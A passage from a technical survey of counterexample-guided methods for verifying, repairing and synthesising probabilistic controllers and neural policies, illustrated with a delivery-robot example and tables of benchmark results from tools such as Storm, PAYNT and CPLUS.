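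The 18 optimal networks mentioned earlier were already optimal as first drafts, so they provide no evidence about repair. That evidence comes from six further runs with a stricter requirement, that the taxi complete two jobs and never carry a passenger while it has fewer than 4 units of fuel. Five of the six first drafts met the requirement. The sixth failed completely, and dataset repair corrected it before Storm's feedback was needed.

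Only one of the 24 runs used the feedback. Its first draft met the requirement with probability 1 but chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states. Dataset repair turned it into the network mentioned earlier, which chose an optimal action in 98.4% of the states but met the requirement with probability 0. One round of feedback brought the probability back to 1.

This repair succeeded, but it fixed a fault that the pipeline had created. The pipeline kept the most accurate network from the dataset repair and started recording the best verified one only after that. If it had checked and kept the first draft, this repair would have been unnecessary.

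The case was also unusually easy to diagnose. The network met the requirement with probability 0, so the simulated run was almost certain to be part of a failure. A single simulated run of the delivery robot's original policy would reach the goal with probability 31/36 and show nothing wrong. The loop isn't guaranteed to succeed. Gross allowed five checks each time the pipeline ran. After that, the pipeline returns the best network that Storm has checked, even if it violates the requirement.

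### Comparing the signals

| Method | What the learner receives | What it changes | Does the loop have to end? | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Li | Feature totals of failing paths | The reward function | Yes, and with a safe policy | Grid, cart-pole, mountain car |
| Carr and colleagues | New training runs from critical states | The network, or the controller's memory | Only because of a limit on rounds | Grid tasks and standard POMDPs |
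| Boetius and Leue | Initial states that lead to a violation | The critic and the policy | No | None |
| Gross | The probability, sampled decisions and one run | Weights that a language model writes | Only because of a limit on rounds | One repaired network |

Only Zhou and Li use counterexamples in the sense of the earlier sections. Their algorithm would guarantee a safe result even without counterexamples, because it starts with a safe policy and returns only policies that have passed the check. The same precaution would work in the other loops, where an engineer who has any safe policy, however poorly it performs, can return it if repair fails.

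### New faults and lost performance

Gross's dataset repair broke one decision that mattered while correcting many that did not. Retraining can do the same, so after each round the engineer has to recheck every requirement in full, not only the failures that prompted the repair.

Old counterexamples can make this cheaper. After retraining the robot, the engineer can query the policy in s0 and s1 before building the new chain. If it still chooses short and fast, the old critical subsystem already refutes it. If it chooses differently, the full check is still necessary. (The methods in the next section use this idea to rule out many controllers at once.)

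A policy can also become safe by failing at its task. Zhou and Li's safest cart-pole policy lets the pole fall after 8 steps on average, so the cart never moves far enough from the centre to break the rule. In mountain car, the safest policy keeps the car at the bottom of the valley. Their method limits this problem by imitating the expert, but with a bound of 20%, the learned policy never got the car to the top.

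Both Carr and colleagues and Gross include the task in the requirement, such as "reach the goal without a collision". The repair can still worsen qualities the requirement leaves out, such as speed or energy use. The engineer should measure these before and after the repair, and compare the result with the best performance any policy can achieve within the bound. Without that comparison, it is hard to know whether the requirement or the repair caused any loss in performance.

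### Do counterexamples help more than the bare probability?

None of the experiments by Zhou and Li, Carr and colleagues, or Gross answers this question. Zhou and Li compared their method with apprenticeship learning that ignored safety and with the safest policy. Carr and colleagues compared theirs with other POMDP solvers and varied the amount of training data, but all the additional data came from critical states. Gross always gave the language model the probability, the sampled decisions and the simulated run together.

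A suitable experiment would vary only the signal given to the learner and keep the learner, the number of rounds and the amount of data the same. For Carr and colleagues' method, one group of networks could train on runs from critical states and another on the same number of runs from random states. In Gross's pipeline, the language model could receive the probability alone, the probability with random states, or the probability with a smallest critical subsystem. The comparison would need networks that fail at the start, and Gross's first drafts almost never failed.

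For Zhou and Li's method, the control could replace the counterexample's feature totals with those of the whole unsafe policy. This substitution requires only the verdict that the policy failed. In the robot example, the unsafe policy visits the passage and the hall 5/9 times each on average. Subtracting these totals from the safe policy's (0, 1) gives about (−0.56, 0.44), which again penalises the passage and favours the hall. The robot would take the long route with either signal. An experiment would therefore need tasks in which safe and failing runs pass through many of the same states, because a counterexample could then give the learner information that the verdict does not.

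## Searching for a correct controller by ruling out failing designs

The repair loops in the previous section can stop without finding a policy that meets the requirement or showing that none exists. If an engineer can list the possible controllers in advance, a search can either find one that meets the requirement or rule them all out. The list may have millions of entries, so checking them one at a time takes too long. Counterexamples shorten the search, because the part of the model that refutes one controller often refutes many others.

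### Families, designs and conflicts

A family is a finite set of Markov chains that differ in a few open choices. A design is one member, with an option fixed for every choice. The robot's family has three choices with two options each, so it has eight designs, one for each memoryless deterministic policy. A conflict is a set of fixed choices that guarantees a violation, whatever the remaining choices are.

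Češka, Hensel and colleagues (2019), in *Counterexample-Driven Synthesis for Probabilistic Program Sketches*, describe families with sketches, which are PRISM programs with holes. Part of the robot's sketch could look like this:

```
hole ROUTE   either { 0, 1 }   // 0 = short,  1 = long
hole PASSAGE either { 0, 1 }   // 0 = fast,   1 = slow
hole HALL    either { 0, 1 }   // 0 = direct, 1 = careful

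s=0 & ROUTE=0 -> 0.5:(s'=1) + 0.5:(s'=2);
s=0 & ROUTE=1 -> 1:(s'=2);
```

The same hole can occur in several commands. The engineer can also assign costs to options, set a budget and forbid certain combinations. In a case study of an attacker infiltrating a computer network, such constraints reduced the family from 6 · 10¹¹ designs to 6.8 million before the search began.

A family of designs grows quickly with each new choice. *Inductive Synthesis for Probabilistic Programs Reaches New Horizons* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Herman's protocol, in which stations in a ring flip biased coins until the network settles into a stable state. Nine possible biases give nine designs. Giving each station one bit of memory raises the number to 648, and letting its decisions also depend on the bits it can read raises it to 10,368.

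### Proposing a design and learning from its failure

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) searches a family as follows:

1. Pick a design that the search has not yet ruled out. If there is none, stop, because no design meets the requirement.
2. Check the design, and stop if it meets the requirement.
3. Extract a critical subsystem.
4. Find the choices that determine the transitions out of the subsystem's states. Together they form a conflict.
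5. Rule out every design that shares these choices, and return to step 1.

An SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a logical formula, handles steps 1 and 5. At first the formula describes the whole family, and each conflict adds a condition to it.

Suppose the solver first proposes (short, fast, direct) for the robot. The crash probability is 5/36, and the subsystem {s0, s1, crash} alone accounts for 1/9, above the limit of 0.1. This subsystem depends on short and fast but not on the choice in s2, which lies outside it. The conflict is therefore {short, fast}, and the solver adds the condition "not both short and fast".

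| Policies | Crash probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| short, fast, direct | 0.139 | fails the check |
| short, fast, careful | 0.128 | discarded without a check |
| short, slow, direct | 0.056 | meets the limit |
| short, slow, careful | 0.044 | meets the limit |
| long, fast or slow, direct | 0.05 | both meet the limit |
| long, fast or slow, careful | 0.03 | both meet the limit |

One check removes two policies. The other six meet the limit, so the search ends with the next proposal, whichever it is.

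This never discards a correct design. Every design with the choices short and fast contains the same three states and the same transitions between them, so it also exceeds the limit. The search must end because the family is finite and each failed check removes at least the design that failed.

Requirements with a lower bound need an extra precaution. Suppose the robot must reach the goal with probability at least 0.9, and a fourth choice determines whether a crashed robot stays where it is or calls a technician, who takes it to the goal. If it stays, the crash state is a dead end and the same subsystem proves a violation. But {short, fast} is not a conflict, because a robot that makes those choices and calls the technician reaches the goal with probability 1. Češka, Hensel and colleagues therefore include the dead ends among the critical states, which makes the conflict {short, fast, stay}.

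### How much the conflicts save

The number of designs that a conflict removes depends on the limit. Every robot policy has a crash probability of at least 0.03, so none can meet a limit of 0.02 or 0.029. With a limit of 0.02, four checks can rule out all eight policies, because two choices are always enough for a conflict. With a limit of 0.029, the search needs five checks. Driving slowly through the passage contributes only 0.028 to the crash probability, which is below this limit, so the conflicts for the two policies that choose short and slow must also include the choice in the hall.

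The experiments by Češka, Hensel and colleagues show the same effect on a larger scale. They mostly used limits below the best attainable value, so the search had to rule out the whole family and could not finish early by luck. The table gives each limit as a percentage of that value and compares the search's running time with the time needed to check every design.

| Case study | Designs | Average states per design | Limit | Speed-up |
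|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 260,000 | 5,000 | 70% | 100 times |
| | | | 95% | 23 times |
| Network intrusion | 6.8 million | 500 | 70% | 2,200 times |
| | | | 80% | 250 times |
| | | | 90% | 5 times |
| Grid | 1,800 | 100,000 | 98% | 3 times |

An engineer rarely knows how far a limit is from the best attainable value, so the speed-up for a new problem is hard to predict. The speed-up also depends on where the choices are in the model. Conflicts stay small if each choice affects only a local region of the chain, but if a choice affects states throughout the chain, nearly every critical subsystem depends on it.

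### Checking many designs at once

Another method, abstraction refinement, starts with the whole family of designs instead of a single one. It builds an MDP in which every design choice is still open, then computes the lowest and highest crash probabilities. If the highest is within the limit, every design meets the requirement, and if the lowest is above the limit, every design violates it. Otherwise, the result may be inconclusive, so the method splits the family and checks each part separately. *Model Repair Revamped* (Češka, Dehnert and colleagues, 2019) presents this method alongside CEGIS.

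The result can be inconclusive because the MDP allows more behaviour than the family does. For example, the robot from the previous section cannot distinguish junctions A and B. Suppose it starts at each with probability 0.5. Its crash probability is 0.3 at A and 0.05 at B if it turns left, and 0.1 at A and 0.25 at B if it turns right. It has to turn the same way at both junctions, so there are only two designs, and each crashes with probability 0.175. The MDP also allows it to turn right at A and left at B, which gives the minimum crash probability of 0.075. If the limit is 0.1, this minimum suggests that a good design might exist, even though both designs exceed the limit.

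The policy that achieves the minimum also shows where to split, because it uses two different options for the same choice. After the split, one part contains only "left" and the other only "right". Both have a minimum of 0.175, so the method can discard them. But in the worst case, it keeps splitting until every part contains a single design, and checks almost twice as many MDPs as there are designs.

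### Using bounds to find smaller conflicts

Andriushchenko and colleagues combine the two methods. A critical subsystem normally treats every state outside it as safe. But if analysis of the MDP shows that the crash probability from a state is at least 0.03 under every design, the counterexample can use that bound without including the state's choices.

The robot with a limit of 0.04 illustrates the gain. Without bounds, the search may need four conflicts:

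- {short, fast}
- {short, slow, direct}
- {short, slow, careful}
- {long, direct}

The lowest crash probabilities over all policies are 0.03 for s0, 0.056 for s1 and 0.03 for s2. If a design takes the short route, the crash probability is therefore at least

0.5 · 0.056 + 0.5 · 0.03 = 0.043,

whatever it does in the passage and the hall. This exceeds 0.04, so {short} is already a conflict and removes four policies at once. The conflict {long, direct} removes two more, leaving the two policies that take the long route and drive carefully.

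To compute such a conflict, the program first replaces the transitions of each state that depends on an open choice with a shortcut, which leads to a crash with probability equal to the state's lower bound and to safety otherwise. If the resulting chain does not violate the requirement, the program restores the original transitions of one of these states, adds that state's choices to the conflict and checks again. It gives priority to states that add few new choices. It runs at most as many checks as there are choices in the family.

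The procedure does not look for the smallest subsystem, which is NP-hard to find and may not rule out the most designs. In one of the paper's examples, a subsystem with three states depends on two choices, while another with four states depends on only one. The four-state subsystem therefore has the smaller conflict and rules out more designs.

In a maze with a million designs, the older method took 2.6 seconds to find each conflict, and its conflicts contained 24% of the choices on average. The new method found larger conflicts, containing 63% of the choices without bounds and 46% when it used them. But it took 0.012 seconds for each, so it could find about 200 in the time the older method took to find one.

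The combined method alternates between splitting the family and extracting conflicts, and gives more time to whichever is removing designs faster. The next table covers the harder of the two limits tested for each model, which again no design meets.

| Model | Designs | CEGIS | Splitting | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 65,000 | 93 s | 540 s | 33 s |
| Maze | 1 million | 6,069 s | 26 s | 9 s |
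| Power management | 43 million | 2,782 s | 81 s | 76 s |
| Pole | 1.3 million | over 2 h | 23 s | 6 s |
| Herman's protocol | 500 | over 2 h | 269 s | 29 s |

On a version of Herman's protocol with 3.1 million designs, the combined method took 13.4 minutes to show that none met the limit. Splitting alone took 47 hours, and checking the designs one by one would have taken a little over 27 hours, so the combined method was about 120 times faster than the better alternative. In the same family, it found the best design in 16.8 minutes and one guaranteed to be within 5% of the best in 5.1 minutes.

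### PAYNT and a closer link to the solver

The public tool PAYNT, which Andriushchenko, Češka and others presented in 2021, implements these methods for PRISM sketches and for controllers with partial observation. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) presents a related method that searches for policies represented as small decision trees, which an engineer can read.

Extracting a good conflict from a failed design can still take a long time. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2025) avoids this step by checking designs before they are complete. The solver fixes one choice at a time, and Storm checks the MDP that leaves the remaining choices open. For the robot with a limit of 0.04, the solver might fix the short route first. The lowest possible crash probability is then 0.044,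 so the solver can reject the short route before considering the passage or the hall.

The method can also search for a single policy that works in several environments. Suppose someone may switch the robot on in the passage instead of at the start, and the limit of 0.1 applies in both cases. Of the six policies that met the limit from s0, the two that take the long route but drive fast in the passage now fail, with crash probabilities of about 0.21. The four that drive slowly meet the limit from both places.

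Heck and colleagues report that on a few hundred benchmarks their method is generally at least as good as specialised tools. For policies that must be robust and satisfy structural constraints, they report that it is orders of magnitude faster than solving a single large optimisation program. The method can also prove that no decision tree of a given size works in all the environments, which a search can't establish just by failing to find one.

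### Learning a controller with memory

Finite-state controllers with a fixed number of memory states form a family. Each controller needs an action and a next memory state for every combination of memory state and observation, so the family soon becomes too large to list in advance. With three observations and four actions, it contains 64 deterministic controllers for one memory state, 262,144 for two and about 5.2 billion for three.

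*Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, from May 2026, instead builds one controller and adds memory when a counterexample shows that more is needed. The method, CPLUS, adapts L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for inferring a finite automaton from answers to questions. CPLUS queries two programs. The planner DESPOT samples possible futures to suggest an action after any history of observations and actions, and Storm checks complete controllers.

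CPLUS records the planner's actions in a table. Each row stands for a sequence of past observations, each column for a possible continuation, and each entry contains the planner's actions during that continuation. If two rows have the same entries, CPLUS treats them as one memory state. This is a guess, because the planner's actions might differ for a continuation that is not in the table yet.

The paper illustrates the procedure with a robot that moves on a four-by-three grid and can sense only the colour of its current cell. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot in place. The robot has to avoid bad cells and stay inside the grid with probability above 0.7.

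1. At first the table contains only the planner's first action, which is to go right. The resulting controller has one memory state and always goes right.
2. Storm finds that four successful moves to the right take the robot out of the grid. This path has probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, which is more than the 0.3 that the requirement allows.
3. CPLUS compares the controller with the planner along this path. The planner would have turned upwards before leaving the grid, so the two disagree.
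4. CPLUS adds part of the path to the table as a new column. Histories that looked the same now have different entries, and the next controller has four memory states.
5. The new controller goes right three times and then moves up and down between two safe cells. It stays safe with probability 0.9³, or 0.729, and passes the check.

If the planner's policy meets the requirement, a counterexample is guaranteed to refine the table. Any policy that matched the failing controller along every path in the counterexample would follow those paths with the same probabilities, and would therefore fail too. A safe policy must differ somewhere on those paths, and CPLUS uses that difference to refine the table. If CPLUS finds no difference, the planner's policy is also unsafe, and CPLUS reports failure. This does not prove that the problem has no solution, since a better planner might find one.

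The search may also never end, because the planner's policy may need unlimited memory. CPLUS is guaranteed to finish only if that policy meets the safety requirement with some margin and a finite-state controller can represent it. Any controller that CPLUS returns has passed Storm's check.

DESPOT also gives less weight to later events, so it may accept a distant danger that the requirement forbids. In the experiments, each step reduced the weight by 5%, so a crash after 50 steps counted about 8% as much as an immediate one.

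In the experiments, CPLUS and PAYNT each had 600 seconds per problem. Storm was also run on the problems by itself, exploring the robot's possible beliefs about its position. In the card games, a player watches random draws from a small deck and must work out which card is missing or duplicated.

| Problem | Required probability | CPLUS | PAYNT | Storm's best probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random grids, 10 by 10 | 0.5 | 2 of 5 grids, 3.4 s | 5 of 5 grids, 0.002 s | 0 |
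| Random grids, 20 by 20 | 0.5 | 0 of 5 grids | 4 of 5 grids, 0.01 s | 0 |
| Corridor with 50 steps | 0.99 | 53 memory states, 139 s | none found | 1.00 |
| Missing card, deck of 5 | 0.5 | 118 memory states, 45 s | none found | 0.85 |
| Duplicated card, deck of 4 | 0.5 | 356 memory states, 225 s | none found | 0.56 |
| Duplicated card, deck of 5 | 0.5 | none found | none found | 0.51 |

PAYNT was much faster when a controller with one or two memory states was enough, and usually failed when the task needed more. CPLUS could build controllers with hundreds of memory states, but in the paper's main comparison, at least one of PAYNT and Storm also solved every problem that CPLUS solved. On the card games, CPLUS had the advantage of producing a smaller result. Using Storm's policy as the planner instead of DESPOT, it solved the missing-card problem in 16 seconds with 47 memory states, while Storm's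 own solution used a model with 919 beliefs. These results support the paper's recommendation to use CPLUS alongside the other tools.

An earlier method by Wu, Zhang and Lin (2017), in *Permissive Supervisor Synthesis for Markov Decision Processes through Learning*, also combined L* with probabilistic counterexamples, but it starts with a supervisor that allows every action and then removes behaviour. Each time the model checker finds a violation, the method selects a probable failing path and updates the supervisor to forbid it. The final supervisor may still allow several actions in a state, which leaves room to adapt if conditions change. The method handles requirements with a deadline, and it reports failure at the outset if even the safest policy exceeds the probability limit.

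### Changing probabilities instead of choices

The searches so far select from a finite list of options. A policy that randomises has a continuous range of options, and a small change in its probabilities may be enough to meet the requirement. Suppose that the robot takes the short route, drives direct in the hall, and drives fast in the passage with probability x. The equations become:

p(s0) = 0.5 · p(s1) + 0.025

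p(s1) = 0.2x + 0.05 · (1 − x) + 0.2 · p(s0)

Their solution is p(s0) = (2 + 3x)/36. This must be at most 0.1, so x can be at most 8/15, or about 0.53. The robot can therefore drive fast on slightly more than half of its visits to the passage and still just meet the limit.

Parametric model checking automates this calculation. It treats some probabilities as unknowns and returns a formula instead of a number. Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues (2011) used it in *Model repair for probabilistic systems* to define the problem of model repair. Given a model that violates a requirement, the task is to make it meet the requirement by changing only the transitions out of states that the engineer has declared controllable, and to change them as little as possible. This becomes a nonlinear optimisation problem that minimises the size of the change, with the formula for the crash probability as a constraint.

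A common cost function is the sum of the squared changes, which *Sequential Convex Programming for the Efficient Verification of Parametric MDPs* (2017) gives as an example. To see its effect, let the robot also take the short route only with probability y. The crash probability is then

(0.05 + 0.075xy) / (1 − 0.1y),

and the original policy has x = y = 1. There are many ways to reach the limit of 0.1:

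| Repair | x (fast) | y (short) | Sum of squared changes | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change only the speed | 0.53 | 1 | 0.218 | 0.47 |
| Change only the route | 1 | 0.59 | 0.170 | 0.41 |
| Change both | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.121 | 0.49 |

Squaring penalizes one large change more than two moderate ones, so the optimal repair adjusts both probabilities. If the cost function were the plain sum of the changes, the optimal repair would change only the route. The engineer should therefore choose a cost function that reflects how much each change matters in practice. For instance, if customers notice a slow robot more than a detour, changes in speed should have a greater weight.

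All three repairs reach the limit exactly, because any further change would cost more. They leave no room for errors in the model, so it makes sense to repair for a slightly lower limit, such as 0.09.

A repair is useful only if someone can carry it out. The engineer can program a policy to drive fast half of the time. Lowering the probability of a crash during fast driving from 0.2 to 0.13 would also satisfy the requirement in the model, but the real robot becomes safer only if better brakes or sensors achieve that reduction. Declaring which states are controllable does not guarantee that a repair can be carried out, because some transitions from a controllable state may depend on the policy and others on the floor.

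For larger models the formula can become very long and the optimisation slow. Researchers have tried several ways around this:

- *Sequential Convex Programming for the Efficient Verification of Parametric MDPs* replaces the nonlinear problem with a series of easier convex ones. The result is a local minimum, so a cheaper repair may exist elsewhere.
- Pathak, Ábrahám and colleagues use a greedy method that avoids expensive computations. Such methods benefit when each change moves the result in a known direction. For the robot, every reduction in x lowers the crash probability, so a program could reduce x step by step until the policy passes.
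- Chatzieleftheriou and Katsaros repair a simplified version of the chain and measure its distance from the original.
- Chen, Hahn and colleagues (2013), in *Model Repair for Markov Decision Processes*, extend the problem to models with open choices and solve it approximately.

Standard model repair also neither adds nor removes transitions, so it can make the short route as rare as necessary but cannot eliminate it. Češka, Dehnert and colleagues treat removing or adding transitions as a choice within a family, so that CEGIS or splitting can search for a repair within a budget. A family can also include probabilities if the engineer limits them to a few values. If x may be any multiple of 0.1, the highest value that meets the robot's limit is 0.5, which gives a crash probability of 0.097.

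## Working with state spaces too large to enumerate

The searches in the previous section call a model checker repeatedly, and each call requires the model to fit into memory, which many models are too large to do. Ten variables with ten values each give 10¹⁰ states. Storing one 8-byte number per state, such as its crash probability, takes 80 GB, and interval iteration needs two such numbers per state. An eleventh ten-valued variable multiplies both the number of states and the memory by ten. Verification researchers call this growth the state-space explosion.

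### Where the time and memory go

Checking a policy has several costs, and the largest one determines which remedy is worth trying.

- Building the states takes memory for the states and even more for their transitions. With five successors per state, the probabilities in the example above would take 400 GB.
- Querying the policy takes time in proportion to the number of states. In COOL-MC's collision model with a million states, building the chain took about 3 milliseconds per state, including the queries. At that rate, 10¹⁰ states would take almost a year. The small reasoning model mentioned earlier needed over 14 minutes per state.
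- Solving the equations took 0.226 milliseconds per state in the same collision model, which comes to about 26 days for 10¹⁰ states if the time grows in proportion.
- Extracting a counterexample can fail on a chain that the checker solves easily, as the exact search for smallest subsystems sometimes did in Jansen's tests.

Giving each variable five values instead of ten reduces the model to 9.8 million states, and storing one number per state then takes only 78 MB. However, the verdict applies to this coarser model, and the engineer does not know whether the real crash probability is higher or lower. The methods below keep a defined relation to the original model.

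### Decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram (BDD) stores a set of states as a graph of yes-or-no questions. The program writes each state as a list of bits. To check whether a state is in the set, it starts at the top node, reads one bit at each node and follows one of two arrows until it reaches 1 (the state is in the set) or 0 (it is not). Identical parts of the graph appear only once, and the diagram skips bits that make no difference. With four bits for each of the ten variables, the set "fuel is 0" needs only four nodes that test a bit, although it contains a billion states.

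A multi-terminal binary decision diagram (MTBDD) can have arbitrary numbers at its leaves instead of only 0 and 1. It can store all transition probabilities of a chain as a function of the bits that encode a state and its successor.

The size of the diagram depends heavily on the order of the questions. For example, a diagram for the set of states in which two 20-bit numbers are equal has 62 nodes if it compares the numbers bit by bit. If all the bits of the first number come before those of the second, the diagram needs a separate node for each possible value of the first number and grows to 3,145,727 nodes.

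Decision diagrams work best for models with many similar components, few distinct probabilities, and conditions that involve few variables. Even then, value iteration can undo the compression. It starts with the same value in almost every state, but after some rounds nearly every state may have its own. The diagram then needs a separate end node for each value and takes more memory than a plain list. Hahn and Hartmanns (2020), in *Symblicit Exploration and Elimination for Probabilistic Model Checking*, avoid this by using a diagram only for the reachable states and their predecessors. Their program turns states into ordinary entries one at a time, and removes each entry as soon as it has also processed all the state's predecessors. Removing the robot's passage, for example, leaves direct transitions from s0 to the goal (0.3), to a crash (0.1) and back to s0 (0.1). This keeps few entries in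 memory at any time, and Hahn and Hartmanns report checking very large models with very little memory.

A neural policy can destroy the regularity that diagrams need. A guard such as "fuel > 0" depends on one variable, but a network's decision usually depends on weighted sums of all of them. The set of states where it drives fast may therefore have an irregular boundary that no variable ordering simplifies. If the network also randomises, its action probabilities may differ slightly in every state. Diagrams also don't reduce the number of queries to the network, unless the program can translate the network into logical conditions.

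### Searching for counterexamples in a diagram

Jansen adapted the global and local searches for critical subsystems to decision diagrams, so that they work with sets of states and never list the whole chain. The next table compares local search on diagrams with ordinary global search and with logic-solver search (explained below). Each entry gives the size of the subsystem and the time taken. Runs were limited to one hour and 4 GB of memory.

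| Model | States | λ | Ordinary search | Decision diagrams | Logic solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowds | 829,669 | 0.1 | 591, 1.2 s | 436, 32 s | 492, 516 s |
| Crowds | 4.2 billion | 0.4 | none reported | 28,771, 72 s | over 1 h |
| Crowds | 10¹⁶ | 0.2 | too large to store | 76,007, 50 min | none reported |
| Contract signing | 1,654,782 | 0.48 | 354,825, 218 s | 372,197, 1.2 s | 368,706, 46 min |
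| Leader election | 12,302 | 0.5 | 6,157, 0.2 s | 6,160, 120 s | 6,161, 512 s |
| Leader election | 458,847 | 0.5 | 229,431, 587 s | over 1 h | out of memory |

A violation can be provable even in a chain that is too large to check. The largest Crowds model has more than 10¹⁶ states, and PRISM could not compute the probability of the bad event in it. The search used less than 873 MB and found a subsystem of 76,007 states, which is enough to prove that this probability exceeds 0.2.

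This result depends on the protocol. Crowds is regular, and a tiny part of its chain was enough to exceed the threshold. Leader election has far fewer states, yet the diagram search was 600 times slower than the ordinary search on the smaller model and did not finish on the larger one. Subsystem size cannot be the only reason, since the contract signing subsystem is 60 times larger than the one for the small leader election model and took a second to find. The difficulty is probably that leader election has a huge number of equally improbable paths, and the search has to collect very many of them. None of these chains came from a neural policy.

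### Bounded search with logic solvers

Bounded model checking describes all crashing runs of a fixed length n in one logical formula:

start(x₀) and step(x₀, x₁) and … and step(xₙ₋₁, xₙ) and crash(xₙ)

Here x₀ to xₙ are the bits of the successive states. A SAT solver searches for values that make the formula true, and each solution is a violating path. The program adds the path's probability to a running total, adds a condition that excludes this path, and runs the solver again. When no solutions remain, it increases n. For the robot, n = 2 gives the two paths through the passage and the hall, n = 3 gives none, and n = 4 gives the two paths with one return to the start.

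The solver does not search for paths in order of probability. At n = 4 it may find the robot's path with probability 0.0025 before the one with 0.01, and in a larger model it may first return thousands of paths with negligible probability. An SMT solver can also handle arithmetic, so the search can be limited to paths with a probability of at least, say, 0.005. Jansen reports that this reduces the number of searches in most cases. He also tried steering a SAT solver towards probable transitions, with mixed results. On a Crowds model with 3,515 states, the steered search found a subsystem of the same size but took 198 seconds instead of 64.

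Bounded search runs out of memory quickly, because every path found adds a condition and the solver derives many more. In Jansen's tests, decision diagrams were usually the better choice. Bounded search is more useful when a few short paths account for most of the violation. It can't show that a policy is safe in the long run, because there may always be longer crashing paths. But if the requirement has a deadline of h steps, finding every path up to length h gives the exact probability.

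### Merging states and splitting them again

Abstraction groups many states into one abstract state and keeps every behaviour that any of them has. The abstract model is smaller but has more choices. Suppose a program merges the robot's passage and hall into one state, the corridor, while the policy remains short, fast and direct. The robot now always goes from s0 to the corridor. There the abstract model can continue as in the passage or as in the hall, because it no longer records which of the two the robot is in.

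The highest crash probability in this model satisfies p = 0.2 + 0.2 · p, so it is 0.25. The lowest is 0.05. The true value, 5/36 (about 0.139), must lie between them. The abstract model would be enough to prove the policy safe if the limit were 0.3, or to prove a violation if it were 0.04, but with a limit of 0.15 it proves neither.

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement uses each failed proof to decide which abstract states to split. In ordinary model checking, a failed proof produces a path to a bad state in the abstract model, and the program tests whether that path exists in the original model. If it doesn't, the counterexample is spurious, and the program splits an abstract state to remove the path. It repeats this until it finds a real path or the abstract model has no paths to a bad state.

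In a probabilistic model, a counterexample can be spurious even though all its paths exist. The abstract path from s0 through the corridor to a crash has probability 0.2, which exceeds the limit of 0.15, so it is a counterexample by itself. It corresponds to two paths in the original chain, with probabilities 0.1 and 0.025. Their total of 0.125 is below the limit, so they do not prove a violation.

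This doesn't prove that the policy is safe either. If the limit were 0.13, the same two paths would again be too few, but the policy would violate the requirement. Adding the paths with one return to the start would prove the violation by raising the total to 0.1375. After each failed test, the program therefore has to decide whether to collect more paths or split a state. For the limit of 0.15, splitting the corridor into passage and hall settles the question, which collecting paths can't do because their total stays below 0.139. Ábrahám and colleagues mention that researchers have used sets of violating paths in this way to refine abstractions of probabilistic programs.

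### Predicates for neural policies

One way to form abstract states is to choose a few yes-or-no questions, called predicates, such as "is the fuel below 4?", and group the states for which all the answers are the same. Twenty predicates give at most about a million abstract states, however many states the original model has.

Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, applied predicate abstraction to neural policies in 2022. To decide whether action *a* leads from abstract state A to abstract state B, their program must check whether A contains a state where the network chooses *a* and *a* leads to B. This check involves the network's weights, so even a single transition can be hard to compute. But one check covers all the states in A, so the program does not have to query them separately.

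*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) lists the method's restrictions: it needs access to the network's weights and a formal model of the task, most of its optimisations work only for one common type of neuron (ReLU), and a person has to supply the predicates. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, removed the last restriction by refining the predicates automatically. They had to deal with an additional kind of spurious path. Suppose an abstract state contains some states where the network drives fast and others where it drives slowly. An abstract path may then use the fast action even though every real run that arrives there reaches a state where the network drives slowly. In their experiments, no other approach proved any policy safe.

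Both papers used models without probabilities. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extended the method to probability limits. Computing the abstract states needed little change, but refinement became much more complex because a set of paths can be spurious in several ways at once. The algorithm decides whether a policy's crash probability stays within a given limit, and repeated runs with different limits give upper and lower bounds on that probability. Vinzent and colleagues report that these bounds were informative, but that translating the policies into input for leading probabilistic model checkers was ineffective.

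### Neural policies on continuous states

Positions and speeds are real numbers, so a model that uses them directly has infinitely many states. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, handle such models with abstract states that are boxes, meaning a range of values for each variable. Their algorithm, MOSAIC, works as follows:

1. Cover the possible starting states with boxes.
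2. Split each box until the network provably takes the same action everywhere in each piece.
3. For every outcome of that action, calculate a box that contains all possible next states.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the time limit. A box that contains any failure state counts as a failure.
5. Treat the pieces of a box as choices in an MDP, and compute the highest failure probability.

The result is an upper bound for every starting state in a box. If the bound is too high, the algorithm splits the box and tries again.

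Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on a pendulum and on a pole balanced on a cart. The networks had three layers of 64 neurons, and a fault made the motor carry out each action twice with probability 0.2. The largest time limit they report is 7 steps. For the pendulum, the analysis took about 50 minutes and produced about 225,000 abstract states after refinement. For the cart and pole, which have four variables instead of two, it took about 30 minutes and produced about 75,000 abstract states.

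Randomised policies need a further step because action probabilities can vary within a box. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) use mixed-integer programs to compute the lowest and highest probability of each action. The abstract model then has intervals instead of fixed probabilities, and the checker uses the worst-case values within them.

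If the intervals are too wide, a policy that meets its limit can appear to violate it. The delivery robot's randomised policy from earlier takes the short route with probability 0.55 and crashes with probability 0.097, below the limit of 0.1. If the analysis only establishes that the probability of the short route is between 0.5 and 0.6, the upper bound on the crash probability is 0.101, which is over the limit. With an interval from 0.54 to 0.56, the bound is 0.0975, and the policy passes. Bacci and Parker therefore split regions until no interval is wider than a chosen maximum.

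They also tried octagons, whose diagonal edges can follow the network's decisions more closely than boxes. An optional step saves time by merging a new region into an earlier one that contains it. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons, and each run could take three hours.

| Task | Steps | Regions | Widest interval | Merging | Abstract states | Upper bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
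| Bouncing ball | 20 | boxes | 0.1 | yes | 7,796 | 0.63 | 30 min |
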